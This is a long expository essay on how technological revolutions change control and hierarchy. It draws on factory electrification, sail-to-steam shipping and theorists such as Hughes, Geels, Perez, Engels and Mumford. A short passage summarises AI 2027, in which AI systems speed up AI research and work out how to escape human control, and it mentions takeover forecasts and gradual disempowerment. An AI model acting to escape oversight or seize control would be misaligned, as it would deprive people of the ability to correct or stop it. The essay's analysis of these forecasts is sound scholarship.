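# Systemic accounts of technological revolution: control, power and hierarchy

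## Two ways to explain a technological revolution

A technological revolution is a period in which a new technology, or a cluster of them, changes how most of an economy produces things and how people live. Economists call the technologies behind such periods "general purpose technologies". Damron (2025) notes in *Gains from factory electrification* that almost every list of them includes steam, electricity and computing. Many people now expect AI to be included too.

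Writers explain technological revolutions in two broad ways. Some start from the machine and explain the other changes by what it can do. Others treat the machine as one part of a larger arrangement of firms, laws, skills and habits, and hold that the whole arrangement changes. The choice between these approaches matters a good deal when explaining who ends up in charge.

### The electric motor, told twice

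Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. As Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network ran from morning to night, even when few machines were working. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's output, and a broken shaft stopped a whole room.

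On this account, the electric motor spread because it was better than the machine it replaced. It wasted less energy and could be started and stopped at will, and once each machine had its own motor, the shafts could be removed. By 1929 motors made up about 78 percent of driving capacity, up from under 5 percent thirty years earlier.

The facts are right, but they leave out most of the reason. Energy came to only about half a percent to three percent of the cost of making a product, so even a large saving hardly showed in the accounts. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works reported that he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times the power of the shafts. What manufacturers gained was freedom over the floor plan, and they gained it in steps. At first owners put a motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of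 machines a short shaft and a motor of its own, and eventually they put a motor on every machine. Now a factory could place its machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and add a wing without rehanging any shafts. An engineer who collected manufacturers' experiences in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. (Many of the people at these engineering meetings were enthusiasts, so the figure deserves some caution.)

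Much of what made this possible happened outside the factory. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought electricity from utilities for 57 percent of it. Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering for free. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also cite legal and financial changes. Utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, and capital flowed into holding companies that ran regional networks centrally. The labour market changed as well, as war and then legislation cut off mass immigration from Europe. Real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, and employers began to choose their workers more carefully and keep them longer. Manufacturing output relative to capital and labour together grew by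 more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. David and Wright conclude that a "purely technological explanation" of this surge is inadequate.

Their case rests largely on timing and on comparisons between industries, so it leaves open how much each cause contributed. Damron uses more detailed evidence from individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. These include 714 cotton mills, for which Damron could control for each mill's fixed characteristics. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity, and their extra capital and energy account for little of the rise in output per worker, so the technology itself mattered. Average wages rose, but the best-paid workers gained most and labour's share of output fell. Corporations also electrified more readily than partnerships or sole owners,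 which suggests that access to capital determined which firms could electrify.

### Systems and capabilities

A sociotechnical system consists of machines and the people, organisations, rules and habits that make them work. An electrified factory is one example, and it is part of a larger system that includes the power station, the holding company and the regulator. A systemic account explains technological change as a change in a whole system of this kind.

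Such accounts share some vocabulary. A regime is the established combination of technology, firms, rules and habits that serves a social need, such as electricity supply. Lock-in occurs when a choice becomes hard to reverse because much else now depends on it. Factory buildings, for example, were designed around heavy shafting, with walls braced to carry it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, along with the changes in organisations and law that this requires.

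A capability-centred forecast derives social outcomes mainly from what the most advanced AI systems can do. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, is a prominent example. As Farrell (2025) summarises it in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, companies use AI to speed up AI research, each improvement hastens the next, and the resulting systems begin to work out how to escape human control. Companies and governments appear throughout, and rivalry between the United States and China may give the AI its opportunity, but the growth of the systems' abilities drives nearly everything else in the scenario. Forecasts of this kind often end in takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people using them, seize decisive control against the will of others.

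### Capability, power and control

People often conflate capability, power and control when they argue about AI. Capability is what a system can do when it has a task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to change what happens in the world or what others do, and it depends on resources and position as well as capability. Control is steering a process towards a goal by observing and correcting it.

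Capability, power and control are easy to tell apart in a textile mill. One motor at a Connecticut mill in the 1890s could drive 1,200 looms, a considerable capability, but it had no power over anybody. An electric utility had power over the mills it supplied because they depended on its current, even though it could not weave cloth itself. A machine operator who varied the speed of a motor controlled one process but had very little say in how the mill was run.

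Claims about AI need the same care. Someone who concludes from a high test score that a model will transform an industry has skipped the steps between capability and power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan describes some of those steps. Methods and capabilities come first, followed by products, early adoption, and finally adaptation by users and organisations. He sees a big gap even between models and products.

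The word "control" causes even more confusion. An AI system that "takes control" may only be steering more processes, as an autopilot does, while people keep the authority to switch it off. In a takeover, nobody can overrule the system. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, the two expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Forecasters of takeover reply that a sufficiently capable system could acquire position and resources for itself. Defining "control" more carefully cannot settle this disagreement, because their claim is about how capability turns into power.

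### Two meanings of hierarchy

A hierarchy is an arrangement in which higher levels direct or constrain lower ones. Most people think of a chain of command, which Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who also worked on early AI, called "formal hierarchy". In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used the word more broadly, for a system of subsystems, each with subsystems of its own, down to some lowest level. Cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs, just as sentences make up paragraphs, though no cell or sentence has authority over the others.

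Simon explained why nesting is so common with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers telephoning. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Suppose each man has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a part. Tempus completes an attempt with probability 0.99^1000, about 44 times in a million. Hora completes a unit with probability 0.99^10, about nine times in ten. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he loses only about 5 parts' work per interruption, while Tempus loses about 100. Multiplying these ratios, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. He concluded that complex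 things arise much faster when they can pass through stable intermediate stages, though he did not want readers to apply the number itself to biology.

This argument does not depend on anyone being in command. In an electricity network, motors sit inside machines, machines inside plants and plants inside a regional grid, whether a cooperative or a holding company runs it. The existence of these levels therefore does not show that the holding company can dictate terms to the plants. Simon added that even where there are bosses, the formal hierarchy exists only on paper, because people in real organisations deal with one another in many ways besides giving and taking orders.

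### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx and his remark that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", while the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes this strong form of determinism from a weak one, which accepts that society also affects technology but still gives technical momentum more weight. For example, strong determinists would say the dynamo was bound to produce giant utilities, while weak determinists would say that legislators and investors shaped the utilities but something like them was coming anyway.

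Jedlička argues that a systemic account can still be deterministic, even though it includes people and institutions. He examines two papers from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which describe harm from AI that builds up across several social systems at once. Kulveit and colleagues call their version gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, even without a takeover. Both papers are systemic, with feedback running between markets, politics and culture, but Jedlička objects that all of this feedback makes matters worse. In these accounts, nobody organises effective opposition and no trend provokes a reaction strong enough to slow it, so the outcome does not depend on anything people decide.

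Jedlička counts this as a serious fault. It is certainly a gap, but a deterministic forecast can still be correct, and a forecaster may have good reasons to think that resistance will fail. Jedlička grants that determinists are useful on hard limits, such as the energy that AI systems need. A capability-centred forecast also doesn't have to be deterministic, since one can believe both that the most capable AI would win a race and that governments could stop the race.

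### Three questions for any account

Since the labels overlap in this way, it helps to put the same three questions to every account, whichever camp its author belongs to.

The unit that changes may be a machine, a firm, a regime or a whole society. In the simple story of the motor, it is the source of mechanical power, whereas David and Wright's unit is large enough to include the labour market.

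Possible limits on the speed of change include the pace of invention, the cost of scrapping equipment that still works, the supply of finance, the law, and unwillingness to change. Factories took decades to electrify, for several of these reasons. Authors who leave institutions out of the unit tend to find few such limits, so their views on what limits change often follow from their answers to the previous question.

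A systemic account of a technological revolution explains who can give orders afterwards and who can refuse them. The ability to refuse matters because people without authority can still have power if others need something from them. When utilities escaped municipal regulation, town governments lost much of this ability. Factory workers may have gained some of it through electrification. David and Wright point out that electrified plants were vulnerable to disruption, which made mature, reliable employees more valuable at a time when labour was already expensive.

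### Chronology

- 1965: The mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which each round of improvement speeds the next.
- 1977: The political theorist Langdon Winner published *Autonomous Technology*, a study of the idea that technology has slipped out of human control.
- 1983: The historian Thomas Hughes published *Networks of Power*, which follows the growth of electricity supply as a whole system in the United States, Britain and Germany.
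- 1989: The economic historian Paul David drew an explicit parallel between the computer and the dynamo.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a writer of science fiction, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after.
- 2010: The statistician Cosma Shalizi replied to such predictions that the Singularity had already happened, in the form of the industrial revolution.
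- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, set out how an AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.
- January 2025: Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment.
- April 2025: *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* appeared within two weeks of each other.
- Later in 2025: Farrell proposed a third position, on which AI is a social technology comparable to markets and bureaucracies.
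- 2026: Jedlička introduced the term "social singularity" for a social rupture that comes from the expectation of a technological breakthrough.

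## How established technologies are replaced, and who can block the change

Most new technologies have to displace an old one that still works and that people already own, repair, insure and regulate. Three frameworks for explaining such replacements have been especially influential. The historian Thomas Hughes studied how large systems grew, Frank Geels studied how challengers break into an established system, and the economist Carlota Perez looked for a recurring pattern in the booms that accompany technological revolutions. All three think a better machine is not enough to displace an old one. But they paid uneven attention to power, and it took some pressure from critics to bring it into the frameworks.

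### How electricity systems grew

Hughes's *Networks of Power* divides the history of electricity supply into overlapping phases. Invention and development come first. Edison's team, for example, designed the lamp, generator, wiring and meter together, since none of them was much use alone. Promoters then carry the system to other places, where engineers adapt it to local law and geography. The system grows until it acquires what Hughes calls momentum. Inventors lead at first, then managers, then financiers and consulting engineers. Hughes's *Managing Change* describes two such engineers from the 1910s and 1920s as entrepreneurs of technology, who saw finance, new institutions and political power as means of bringing a technology into use.

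Technical systems grow unevenly, and Hughes called a part that lags and holds back the whole a "reverse salient", a term from military history for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. The lagging part can also be a law or a shortage of capital. Edison's system could send direct current economically for only about a mile, so a large city needed many small power stations, however good the generators were. Engineers try to turn such a lag into a well-defined, solvable problem. If they fail, rivals may build a different system around the solution, as the promoters of alternating current did by using transformers to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it for customers. Dedehayir and Mäkinen later applied the idea to the personal computer.

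Hughes uses the concept of momentum to explain why mature systems are hard to redirect. Such a system has a lot of equipment, and its trained staff, investors and regulators have reasons to keep it growing in the same direction. *Momentum*, a short introduction to the concept, places it between the belief that technology determines society's future and the belief that people can make whatever they please. A young system is fairly easy to shape, but it gains more influence over society as it ages. Old systems do still decline, and *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds the three phases in its title to the end of Hughes's sequence.

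### Berlin, Chicago and London

Hughes's best evidence that politics matters is his comparison of cities whose engineers had access to much the same technology. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Chicago and Berlin came to rely on a few large power stations in the centre, while London had many small ones scattered throughout. Hughes attributed the difference partly to municipal boundaries and the interests of large potential customers. In his chapter titles, he associates Chicago with "the dominance of technology", London with "the primacy of politics" and Berlin with the coordination of the two.

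Samuel Insull ran Chicago's utility on the principle that most of the cost of electricity lay in equipment. Owning a generator costs nearly the same whether it runs six hours a day or eighteen, so Insull cut prices to attract trams and factories by day as well as households in the evening, and each new customer helped spread the cost. Hughes writes in *American Genesis* that Insull liked to show charts in which London had high prices, high profit margins and low output, and Chicago the reverse. London's suppliers sold light as a luxury to hotels, public buildings and the wealthy. Berlin's utility concentrated on transport and large industry and took little interest in poorer households.

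London's local authorities each had a say over electricity supply in their own district, and nobody below Parliament could decide for the whole city. Hughes held that this fragmentation also impeded London's industry while Chicago's output was rising quickly. This claim about industry is the weakest part of his argument, because Chicago was young and growing fast, and had many other reasons to industrialise.

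Kennedy and Delargy (2025), in *The False Start*, also doubt that local obstruction was the main cause of Britain's slow start, though they agree that it did harm. The Lighting Act of 1882 let local authorities turn away private suppliers without having to supply electricity themselves. If they did admit a company, they could buy it after 21 years for the second-hand value of its equipment. In 1884 nobody was supplying electricity under the Act, and when Parliament extended the term to 42 years in 1888, a wave of new companies followed. But the authorities' powers rested on their control of the streets, and a determined supplier could avoid using the streets. A private company in Liverpool strung its cables across the rooftops and did so well that the city eventually paid £405,000 for it.

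Kennedy and Delargy put more weight on a financial scandal. Electrical companies raised £2.2 million from the British public in 1882, far more than Edison had raised in America. The largest company, Anglo-American Brush, then paid out its cash as a special dividend, and a few months later demanded money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. Its shares collapsed and investors turned away from the industry, so Britain had only weak electrical engineering firms when electrification began in earnest.

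Their study ends in 1888, so it cannot explain why London's supply stayed fragmented for decades afterwards. They also note that the United States and Germany left regulation to local authorities, which encouraged experiments that other towns could copy. Local power itself was therefore probably not the obstacle in London. The difficulty was that many authorities could refuse plans, while no single authority could build for the whole city.

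### Lock-in without an opponent

Lock-in can keep a technology in place even when nobody defends it. The classic example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson built his lines to a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which he knew from the colliery wagonways of north-east England. Isambard Kingdom Brunel gave the Great Western Railway a gauge of just over 7 feet, and his trains proved faster in official trials in 1845. But by then other companies had laid about seven times as much track to Stephenson's gauge, and porters had to move goods from one wagon to another wherever the two gauges met. In 1846 Parliament required most new lines to use the narrower gauge. Each new mile of track then made it more expensive for anyone to use a different one.

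Lock-in is a matter of degree, though. The Great Western converted its last broad-gauge track over a weekend in May 1892. Six years earlier, railway companies in the American South had moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of line by about three inches in two days. They could do this because an association planned the change and made them all switch together. The obstacle in such cases is largely coordination, which people with authority over a whole network can overcome. The owners of the less common equipment usually bear the cost.

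### From sail to steam

Geels built this kind of lock-in into what scholars now call the multi-level perspective. *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (Geels, 2001) distinguishes three levels. At the bottom are niches, sheltered uses in which a new technology can survive while it is still worse than the old one, because someone subsidises it or a few users badly need the one thing it does well. In the middle is the regime, whose engineers, suppliers, users and regulators share rules and habits that lead them to keep improving the technology they know. Around both is the landscape, which includes wars, migration, oil prices and deep-seated values, and which nobody in the niche or regime can change directly. A transition occurs when pressure from the landscape, or tension within the regime, creates an opening for a technology that has already matured in a niche.

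Geels's main example is British shipping between 1780 and 1900. The first steamboats carried passengers on rivers and in harbours and towed sailing ships in and out of port, which made sailing ships more useful. Steamboats were harder to use on oceans because coal took up cargo space, paddle wheels came out of the water in heavy seas, and the engines strained wooden hulls. From 1838 the British government paid steamship lines to carry mail, which gave officials and merchants faster contact with the empire. The subsidies also let shipbuilders experiment during the 1840s with propellers, iron hulls and more efficient engines.

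These parts depended on one another. Propellers shook wooden hulls apart, which gave builders a reason to use iron. But iron disturbed the compass, and shipwrights' rules for wood did not apply to it. Some early iron ships capsized at launch, and one company kept its fleet upright by building a brick wall along the bottom of the hulls. Lloyd's, which classified ships for insurance, issued no rules for iron construction until 1855. Builders combined the propeller, the iron hull and the improved engine in one design only in the late 1850s and early 1860s.

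Events outside shipping then created larger markets for steamships. The Irish famine and the revolutions of 1848 drove emigrants across the Atlantic. The share of European emigrants who went by steamer rose from 45 percent in 1863 to 81 percent in 1866. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, and sailing ships could hardly use it because the winds there were light and variable. Steamships made up 4.7 percent of British tonnage in 1850, 16.6 percent in 1869 and 51 percent in 1883.

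Owners of sailing ships competed with steam by building bigger hulls, installing machinery that reduced the crew, and moving into bulk cargoes such as wheat and coal, for which customers cared more about cost than speed. This kept sail predominant for more than a decade after 1870. The change was also slow because steamships needed deeper harbours, new cranes and coaling stations around the world, which took time to build. The owners of sailing ships could delay the change but, unlike London's local authorities with electricity, they could not veto it.

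The transition from sail to steam also changed who directed ships. In the late eighteenth century, a captain often owned the ship, sailed to a port without knowing whether there was any cargo, and either wrote home for instructions or tried another port. A century later, managers in a central office used the telegraph to redirect ships within hours. Steamships were expensive, so large joint-stock companies came to own them, and from 1875 the major lines formed "conferences", agreements to restrict competition that were often legally binding. These changes required the telegraph and new forms of company as well as the steam engine.

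### Four pathways

Critics objected that this framework made every transition look like a niche technology rising from below. Geels and Schot (2007) responded in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways* by describing four pathways. The pathway a system follows depends on how well developed the new technology is when pressure arrives, and on whether that technology competes with the regime or can be added to it.

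| Pathway | Conditions | What happens to those in charge | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Moderate pressure, no alternative ready | They change course under outside criticism and survive | Dutch cities move from cesspools to sewers |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Large, sudden pressure, no alternative ready | They lose faith, and several novelties compete until one wins | American cities move from horse-drawn carriages to cars |
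| Technological substitution | Strong pressure, alternative ready | Newcomers compete with them and often bring them down | Steamships replace sailing ships |
| Reconfiguration | New components fit into the old system | They adopt the components, which gradually change the whole design | American factories move to mass production |

The electric motor's gradual advance through the factory belongs to the last of these pathways.

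The Dutch sewers are the clearest example of people blocking a change that was already technically possible. In the 1850s doctors found a statistical link between infectious disease and filthy surroundings and demanded action. Builders already knew about bricks, pipes and pumps. But city governments resisted, because they treated health as a private matter and wanted to keep taxes low for the middle classes, who made up most of the roughly 15 percent of the population that could vote. Over the following decades, Pasteur's work on microbes gave the doctors a causal explanation, a popular hygiene movement grew up, and democratisation weakened the councils' resistance by giving them a reason to care about working-class districts. The Hague introduced sewers in 1893 and Amsterdam in 1914.

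### Booms, crashes and what institutions must do

Geels studies one function of society at a time, such as shipping, while Perez studies the whole economy. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five "great surges" since the 1770s, led in turn by mechanised cotton spinning, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and information technology. Each surge lasts about half a century.

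A surge starts with a period of installation. Investors back the new industries, early profits attract more money, and in time share prices bear little relation to what companies earn. Much of this capital pays for infrastructure well ahead of demand, such as the British railways of the 1840s or the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s. Financiers dominate, and the gap between rich and poor tends to widen. Then the market crashes, as it did in 1847, 1929 and 2000.

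Perez calls the period after the crash the turning point. The new infrastructure exists, but the institutions that governments designed for the previous surge no longer fit, and too few people can afford what the new industries can make. She thinks governments must now restrain speculation, shift the advantage from financiers to businesses that invest in production, and spread income widely enough to create a mass market. After 1929 this eventually meant banking regulation, social insurance, stronger trade unions and public support for home loans. If governments succeed, a period of deployment follows in which the technology spreads through the economy and more people share the gains. When the opportunities run out, investors look for something new.

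In this theory, political choices matter most at the turning point, but governments may make them badly or slowly. A depression and a world war came between the crash of 1929 and the prosperity Perez has in mind.

Five surges are a small sample from which to infer a rhythm, and some of the dates fit badly. Perez places the deployment of steel and electricity roughly between the mid-1890s and the First World War, yet American factories made their big productivity gains from electrification in the 1920s. She later treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one event, which helps the theory fit the evidence but makes it harder to refute. The British electrical bubble of 1882 is also awkward for the theory, though it was much smaller than the crashes she writes about. Kennedy and Delargy found that the companies achieved very little with the money they raised, and the crash crippled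 the firms that should have supplied the next stage.

### Politics and the resistance of incumbents

Adrian Smith, Andy Stirling and Frans Berkhout made a more fundamental criticism of Geels's framework in 2005. Geels and Schot quote them as calling it "overly functionalistic". In the framework, regimes seemed to change because pressure had built up and a remedy was available, without anyone having to fight for the outcome. The critics thought this treated very different cases alike and left too little room for agency, meaning people's capacity to choose and act. They wanted to classify transitions partly by how deliberately people coordinated them.

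Geels and Schot replied that people in a regime not only follow its rules but also interpret them, bend them and lobby to change them. They doubted that anyone has ever planned a transition from the outset, and argued that groups coordinate along the way. But they accepted that a model covering fifty years or more tends to obscure individual actors. Geels acknowledges, for example, that his steamship study does not focus much on actors. The study describes the telegraph's transfer of decisions from the captain to the central office mainly as a gain in efficiency.

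*Regime Resistance against Low-Carbon Transitions*, a 2014 article by Geels, treats incumbent companies and government as allies, because ministers want investment, jobs and reliable supply, and companies want favourable rules. It studies British electricity, where the companies that ran coal, gas and nuclear plants were under pressure to cut emissions. Geels found that these companies resisted using four kinds of power. They used instrumental power, such as money, staff and access to ministers, to influence particular decisions. They used discursive power to shape the terms of debate, for instance by stressing the risk of blackouts and high bills. Their material power, which lay in their engineering and financial resources, let the coal industry promise plants that would capture their own carbon. They also had institutional power, because British governments preferred to leave choices to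 the market and were used to consulting the largest companies.

Later events show the strength and limits of this resistance. Coal still supplied about two fifths of British electricity in 2012, but the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. A carbon tax, stricter pollution rules and cheaper alternatives had made coal unprofitable. Several of the large electricity companies had invested in wind farms, so they stayed in business after the technology they once defended was gone. Whether "the incumbents" lost therefore depends on whether the term refers to the coal plants or the companies that owned them.

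Offshore wind also shows that a public body can help a new technology spread. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison of Britain and the Netherlands. The two countries started from similar positions in the early 2000s, but offshore wind then boomed in Britain and stagnated in the Netherlands. The researchers who compared them credited the Crown Estate, which manages the seabed around most of Britain and actively brought public and private organisations together. The Dutch tried to fit the new technology into existing rules. The Netherlands also had an official programme to manage its energy transition by supporting niches, but an evaluation found that established interests were in a position to capture it.

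Flor Avelino's *Power in Sustainability Transitions* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of power. Reinforcive power is the capacity to maintain existing institutions, innovative power is the capacity to create new resources, such as a technology or a source of funds, and transformative power is the capacity to build new institutions. An inventor may have plenty of innovative power but no transformative power, in which case an established company can buy the invention and carry on much as before. Incumbents can also innovate, as the owners of sailing ships did when they adopted iron hulls to keep sail in use. It is often hard to tell innovative from transformative power until the institutions have changed or failed to change.

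### How much the frameworks predict

That difficulty affects all of these theories, because they were mostly developed by working backwards from transitions that had already happened. Geels chose the steamship to illustrate the multi-level perspective, so the case is not an independent test of it. Geels and Schot acknowledge that all their examples are successful transitions and that some fit poorly. For instance, the pathway they use for the shift from horses to cars predicts a long period in which no novelty dominates, but electric trams pulled well ahead of the other replacements for horses before the car overtook them. The levels also depend partly on what the analyst chooses to study. A switch from coal to gas looks like a change of regime to someone who studies fuels, but a minor adjustment to someone who studies the whole electricity system.

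Geels and Schot suggest some signs that a niche technology is ready to break through: its design has settled, powerful backers have joined, its price and performance are improving, and it has more than 5 percent of the market. Their own figures show that passing 5 percent is a poor guide to how fast the technology will then spread. Steamships passed 5 percent of British tonnage soon after 1850 and needed about thirty more years to reach half. Electric trams went from 16 percent of American street railways in 1890 to 97 percent in 1902.

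The technology with the largest early market share may also not be the one that wins. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and only 936 on gasoline. Five years later, gasoline cars made up 86 percent of sales. Someone applying the framework in 1900 could have said that horse-drawn transport was under threat, but would have had little basis for naming its successor.

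Krueger and colleagues similarly find that the multi-level perspective uses the theory of critical transitions mostly as a metaphor, and relies on qualitative case studies rather than models that could anticipate when a new regime will overtake an old one. Some researchers have built computer simulations that reproduce the shift from sail to steam, but this does not show that the simulations can predict future shifts. Geels and Schot would answer that they aim to trace how sequences of events produce an outcome, not to provide a formula. That is a reasonable defence of the framework as history, but the framework is less useful to people who have to make decisions before the outcome is known.

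Comparisons between places are more reliable. Berlin, Chicago and London had similar technology but different institutions, as did Britain and the Netherlands with offshore wind. The researchers chose these cases knowing how they ended, and the places differed in many other ways. But a comparison can show that the same technology produces different systems in different places, which is good evidence against strong technological determinism.

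### AI as a "macro socio-technical regime"

Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, applies this tradition to AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026). Herrera describes a chain of four elements. Finance pays for infrastructure such as chips, data centres and energy supply. Infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability makes productivity possible but does not guarantee it. The chain is also a loop, because investors provide money in expectation of future productivity.

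Problems arise when the elements no longer fit together, which Herrera calls structural misalignment. For example, if expected productivity stays well above what organisations achieve, the owners of data centres may be unable to repay their debts, and firms may automate hastily to justify what they have spent. The productivity an organisation gains from AI depends on its skills, whether it redesigns work around the technology, how concentrated control of infrastructure is, and how fast institutions adapt. Herrera wants governments to watch for misalignments and correct them before they become locked in.

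Herrera takes the idea of "structural power" from the political economist Susan Strange, who used the term for the ability to shape the conditions under which others act. Herrera's examples are Spain and Chile. Spain has European funding, public supercomputers and strong regulation, and Chile is a leader in AI policy within Latin America, but both depend on foreign companies for advanced chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. A country can therefore use AI widely and regulate it competently while others set the terms of its access.

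This distinction between adopting a technology and controlling its supply is the most useful part of the paper. Herrera applies it to AI, but it was already true of mills that used electric power and bought it from a utility. Herrera also gives finance a central role, as Perez does and Geels does not. The paper lists questions for deciding when an AI system has become infrastructure, including whether organisations have come to depend on it and whether it controls access to capabilities that others need.

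The word "regime" contributes less. For Geels, a regime is stable and serves a particular function, such as shipping. He explicitly distinguishes changes of regime from changes that run through the entire economy. Herrera's regime covers the entire economy and is still "emerging", so it is unclear what AI is supposed to replace. Hospitals, banks and schools have their own regimes, with professions and regulators who may be able to refuse AI or insist on conditions, but the framework does not treat these regimes separately. It describes who controls the supply of AI in much more detail than who could block its use.

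Herrera acknowledges that the paper does not test its propositions, and its equations show only that one thing depends on others. Some propositions would be hard to refute, such as the claim that faster and more concentrated development creates a greater need for anticipatory governance, but others could become testable predictions. For example, Herrera proposes that greater capability brings no proportional rise in productivity unless organisations can absorb it. To test this, researchers would have to measure how well organisations can absorb it before they adopt AI, then follow the same organisations through adoption, much as Damron followed individual cotton mills through electrification.

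## Whether some technologies require hierarchy

Berlin, Chicago and London built very different electricity systems from much the same equipment, so the equipment did not determine who ran them. Some machines may still need somebody in command, even if people can choose who that is. European socialists argued about this in the nineteenth century, because many of them hoped that workers who took over the factories could do without bosses.

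### Engels and the cotton mill

Friedrich Engels argued against the anarchists in *On Authority* (1872) that large-scale industry cannot run without authority, which he defined as the imposition of another person's will on ours. He asked his readers to imagine that a revolution had already made the factories the workers' common property. In a cotton mill, the cotton would still pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and one steam engine would drive them all, so everybody would have to start and stop at the same hours. Questions about materials and methods would also come up all day, and once a delegate or a majority vote had settled them, each worker would have to go along with the decision. Engels concluded that large machinery subjects people to a "despotism independent of all social organisation". He thought railways needed a dominant will too, and that on a ship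 in danger everyone's life depended on instant obedience to one person.

Some anarchists had answered that workers would only be giving their delegates a commission, not authority. Engels mocked them for thinking that renaming authority changed it. But his definition of authority is so broad that it covers an owner's order, a lost vote and a timetable. Workers can dismiss a delegate they elected, but not the owner who employs them. Engels shows that a mill needs coordination, but he doesn't settle who gives the orders or who can overrule them. The anarchist writer judgesabo adds in *Read On Authority* that the argument is hard to reconcile with Engels's own politics, since socialism was supposed to free workers from domination by the machine.

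The mill is also a poor example of a permanent necessity, because its workers had to keep common hours only until electric motors replaced the shared engine. Most factories still kept fixed hours, and some installed assembly lines that set everyone's pace, but the power supply no longer required common hours. The ship in a storm is a better example, because the crew has no time to vote.

### Mumford's machine made of people

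Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic of technology, thought this kind of command was thousands of years older than the steam engine. In his 1964 essay "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics", he argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics are small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer who uses them directs them, even when they include machines. They are fairly weak, but they last because many people in many places know how to do the work. Authoritarian technics are built around a large, centrally controlled system. They are immensely powerful, but Mumford considered them inherently unstable.

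Lewis Mumford called the earliest authoritarian system the "megamachine". In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), he described the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids as a machine whose parts were human beings. The builders had ramps, levers and copper tools, but no engines. Their kings could direct thousands of people in specialised tasks because scribes carried orders down and reports back up, and priests made the king's commands sacred. Archaeologists have since found signs that crews were divided into gangs and smaller teams, which fits Mumford's description. One gang called itself the Drunkards of Menkaure, which suggests that the workers kept some independence.

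Engels had argued that machinery makes hierarchy necessary. Mumford thought hierarchy came first and engineers later replaced its human parts with mechanical ones. In his view, this removed the megamachine's old weakness, its dependence on people who might disobey. Modern systems also offered their members a share of the abundance they produced, which he called a "magnificent bribe".

Mumford's account explains why rulers might want large systems, but his two categories leave out much. A rural electricity cooperative, for example, runs a centralised network for members who elect its board. Its engineers give orders about how the network runs, but the members can replace the people who set its prices.

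### Ellul's system without a director

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, described a system that nobody directs, unlike Mumford's megamachine, which has a king at the top. His central term, "technique", covers machines, organisational procedures and the habit of looking for the most efficient way to do everything. According to *Technique and Control*, a book about his work, Ellul held that technique had become autonomous. Each successful application creates new problems, which people try to solve with more technique. Cars, for instance, led to congestion, pollution and urban sprawl, and people responded with traffic engineering, cleaner engines and planning departments. Engineers in one field also depend on advances in others, so no organisation can change course by itself.

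Ellul thought that even the aims of the people at the top had come to fit the system, until technique was "an end in itself". Schools, advertising and entertainment help everyone else to adapt. At work, the front office makes the decisions and the staff below carry them out with as little thought as possible.

*Technique and Control* notes that Ellul plays down the role of governments and companies in promoting innovation. The American military paid for an early electronic computer to do artillery calculations, and the Defense Department funded the network that grew into the internet. In both cases, an organisation with a budget and enemies chose to fund the technology. Propaganda, one of Ellul's main examples, often strengthens the people who run large organisations, so at least some people gain from the system and have reason to defend it.

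Another difficulty is that Ellul's central term, "technique", is very broad. If technique already includes bureaucracy, then the claim that technique brings hierarchy is partly true by definition. The claim is also hard to refute. When a city closes its centre to cars, residents may think they have resisted the system, but a follower of Ellul can reply that the planners used a technique to do it. The political theorist Langdon Winner observes in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that the word "technology" had broadened in the same way. An American dictionary of 1909 defined it as the science of the industrial arts, while the 1961 edition defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with material objects.

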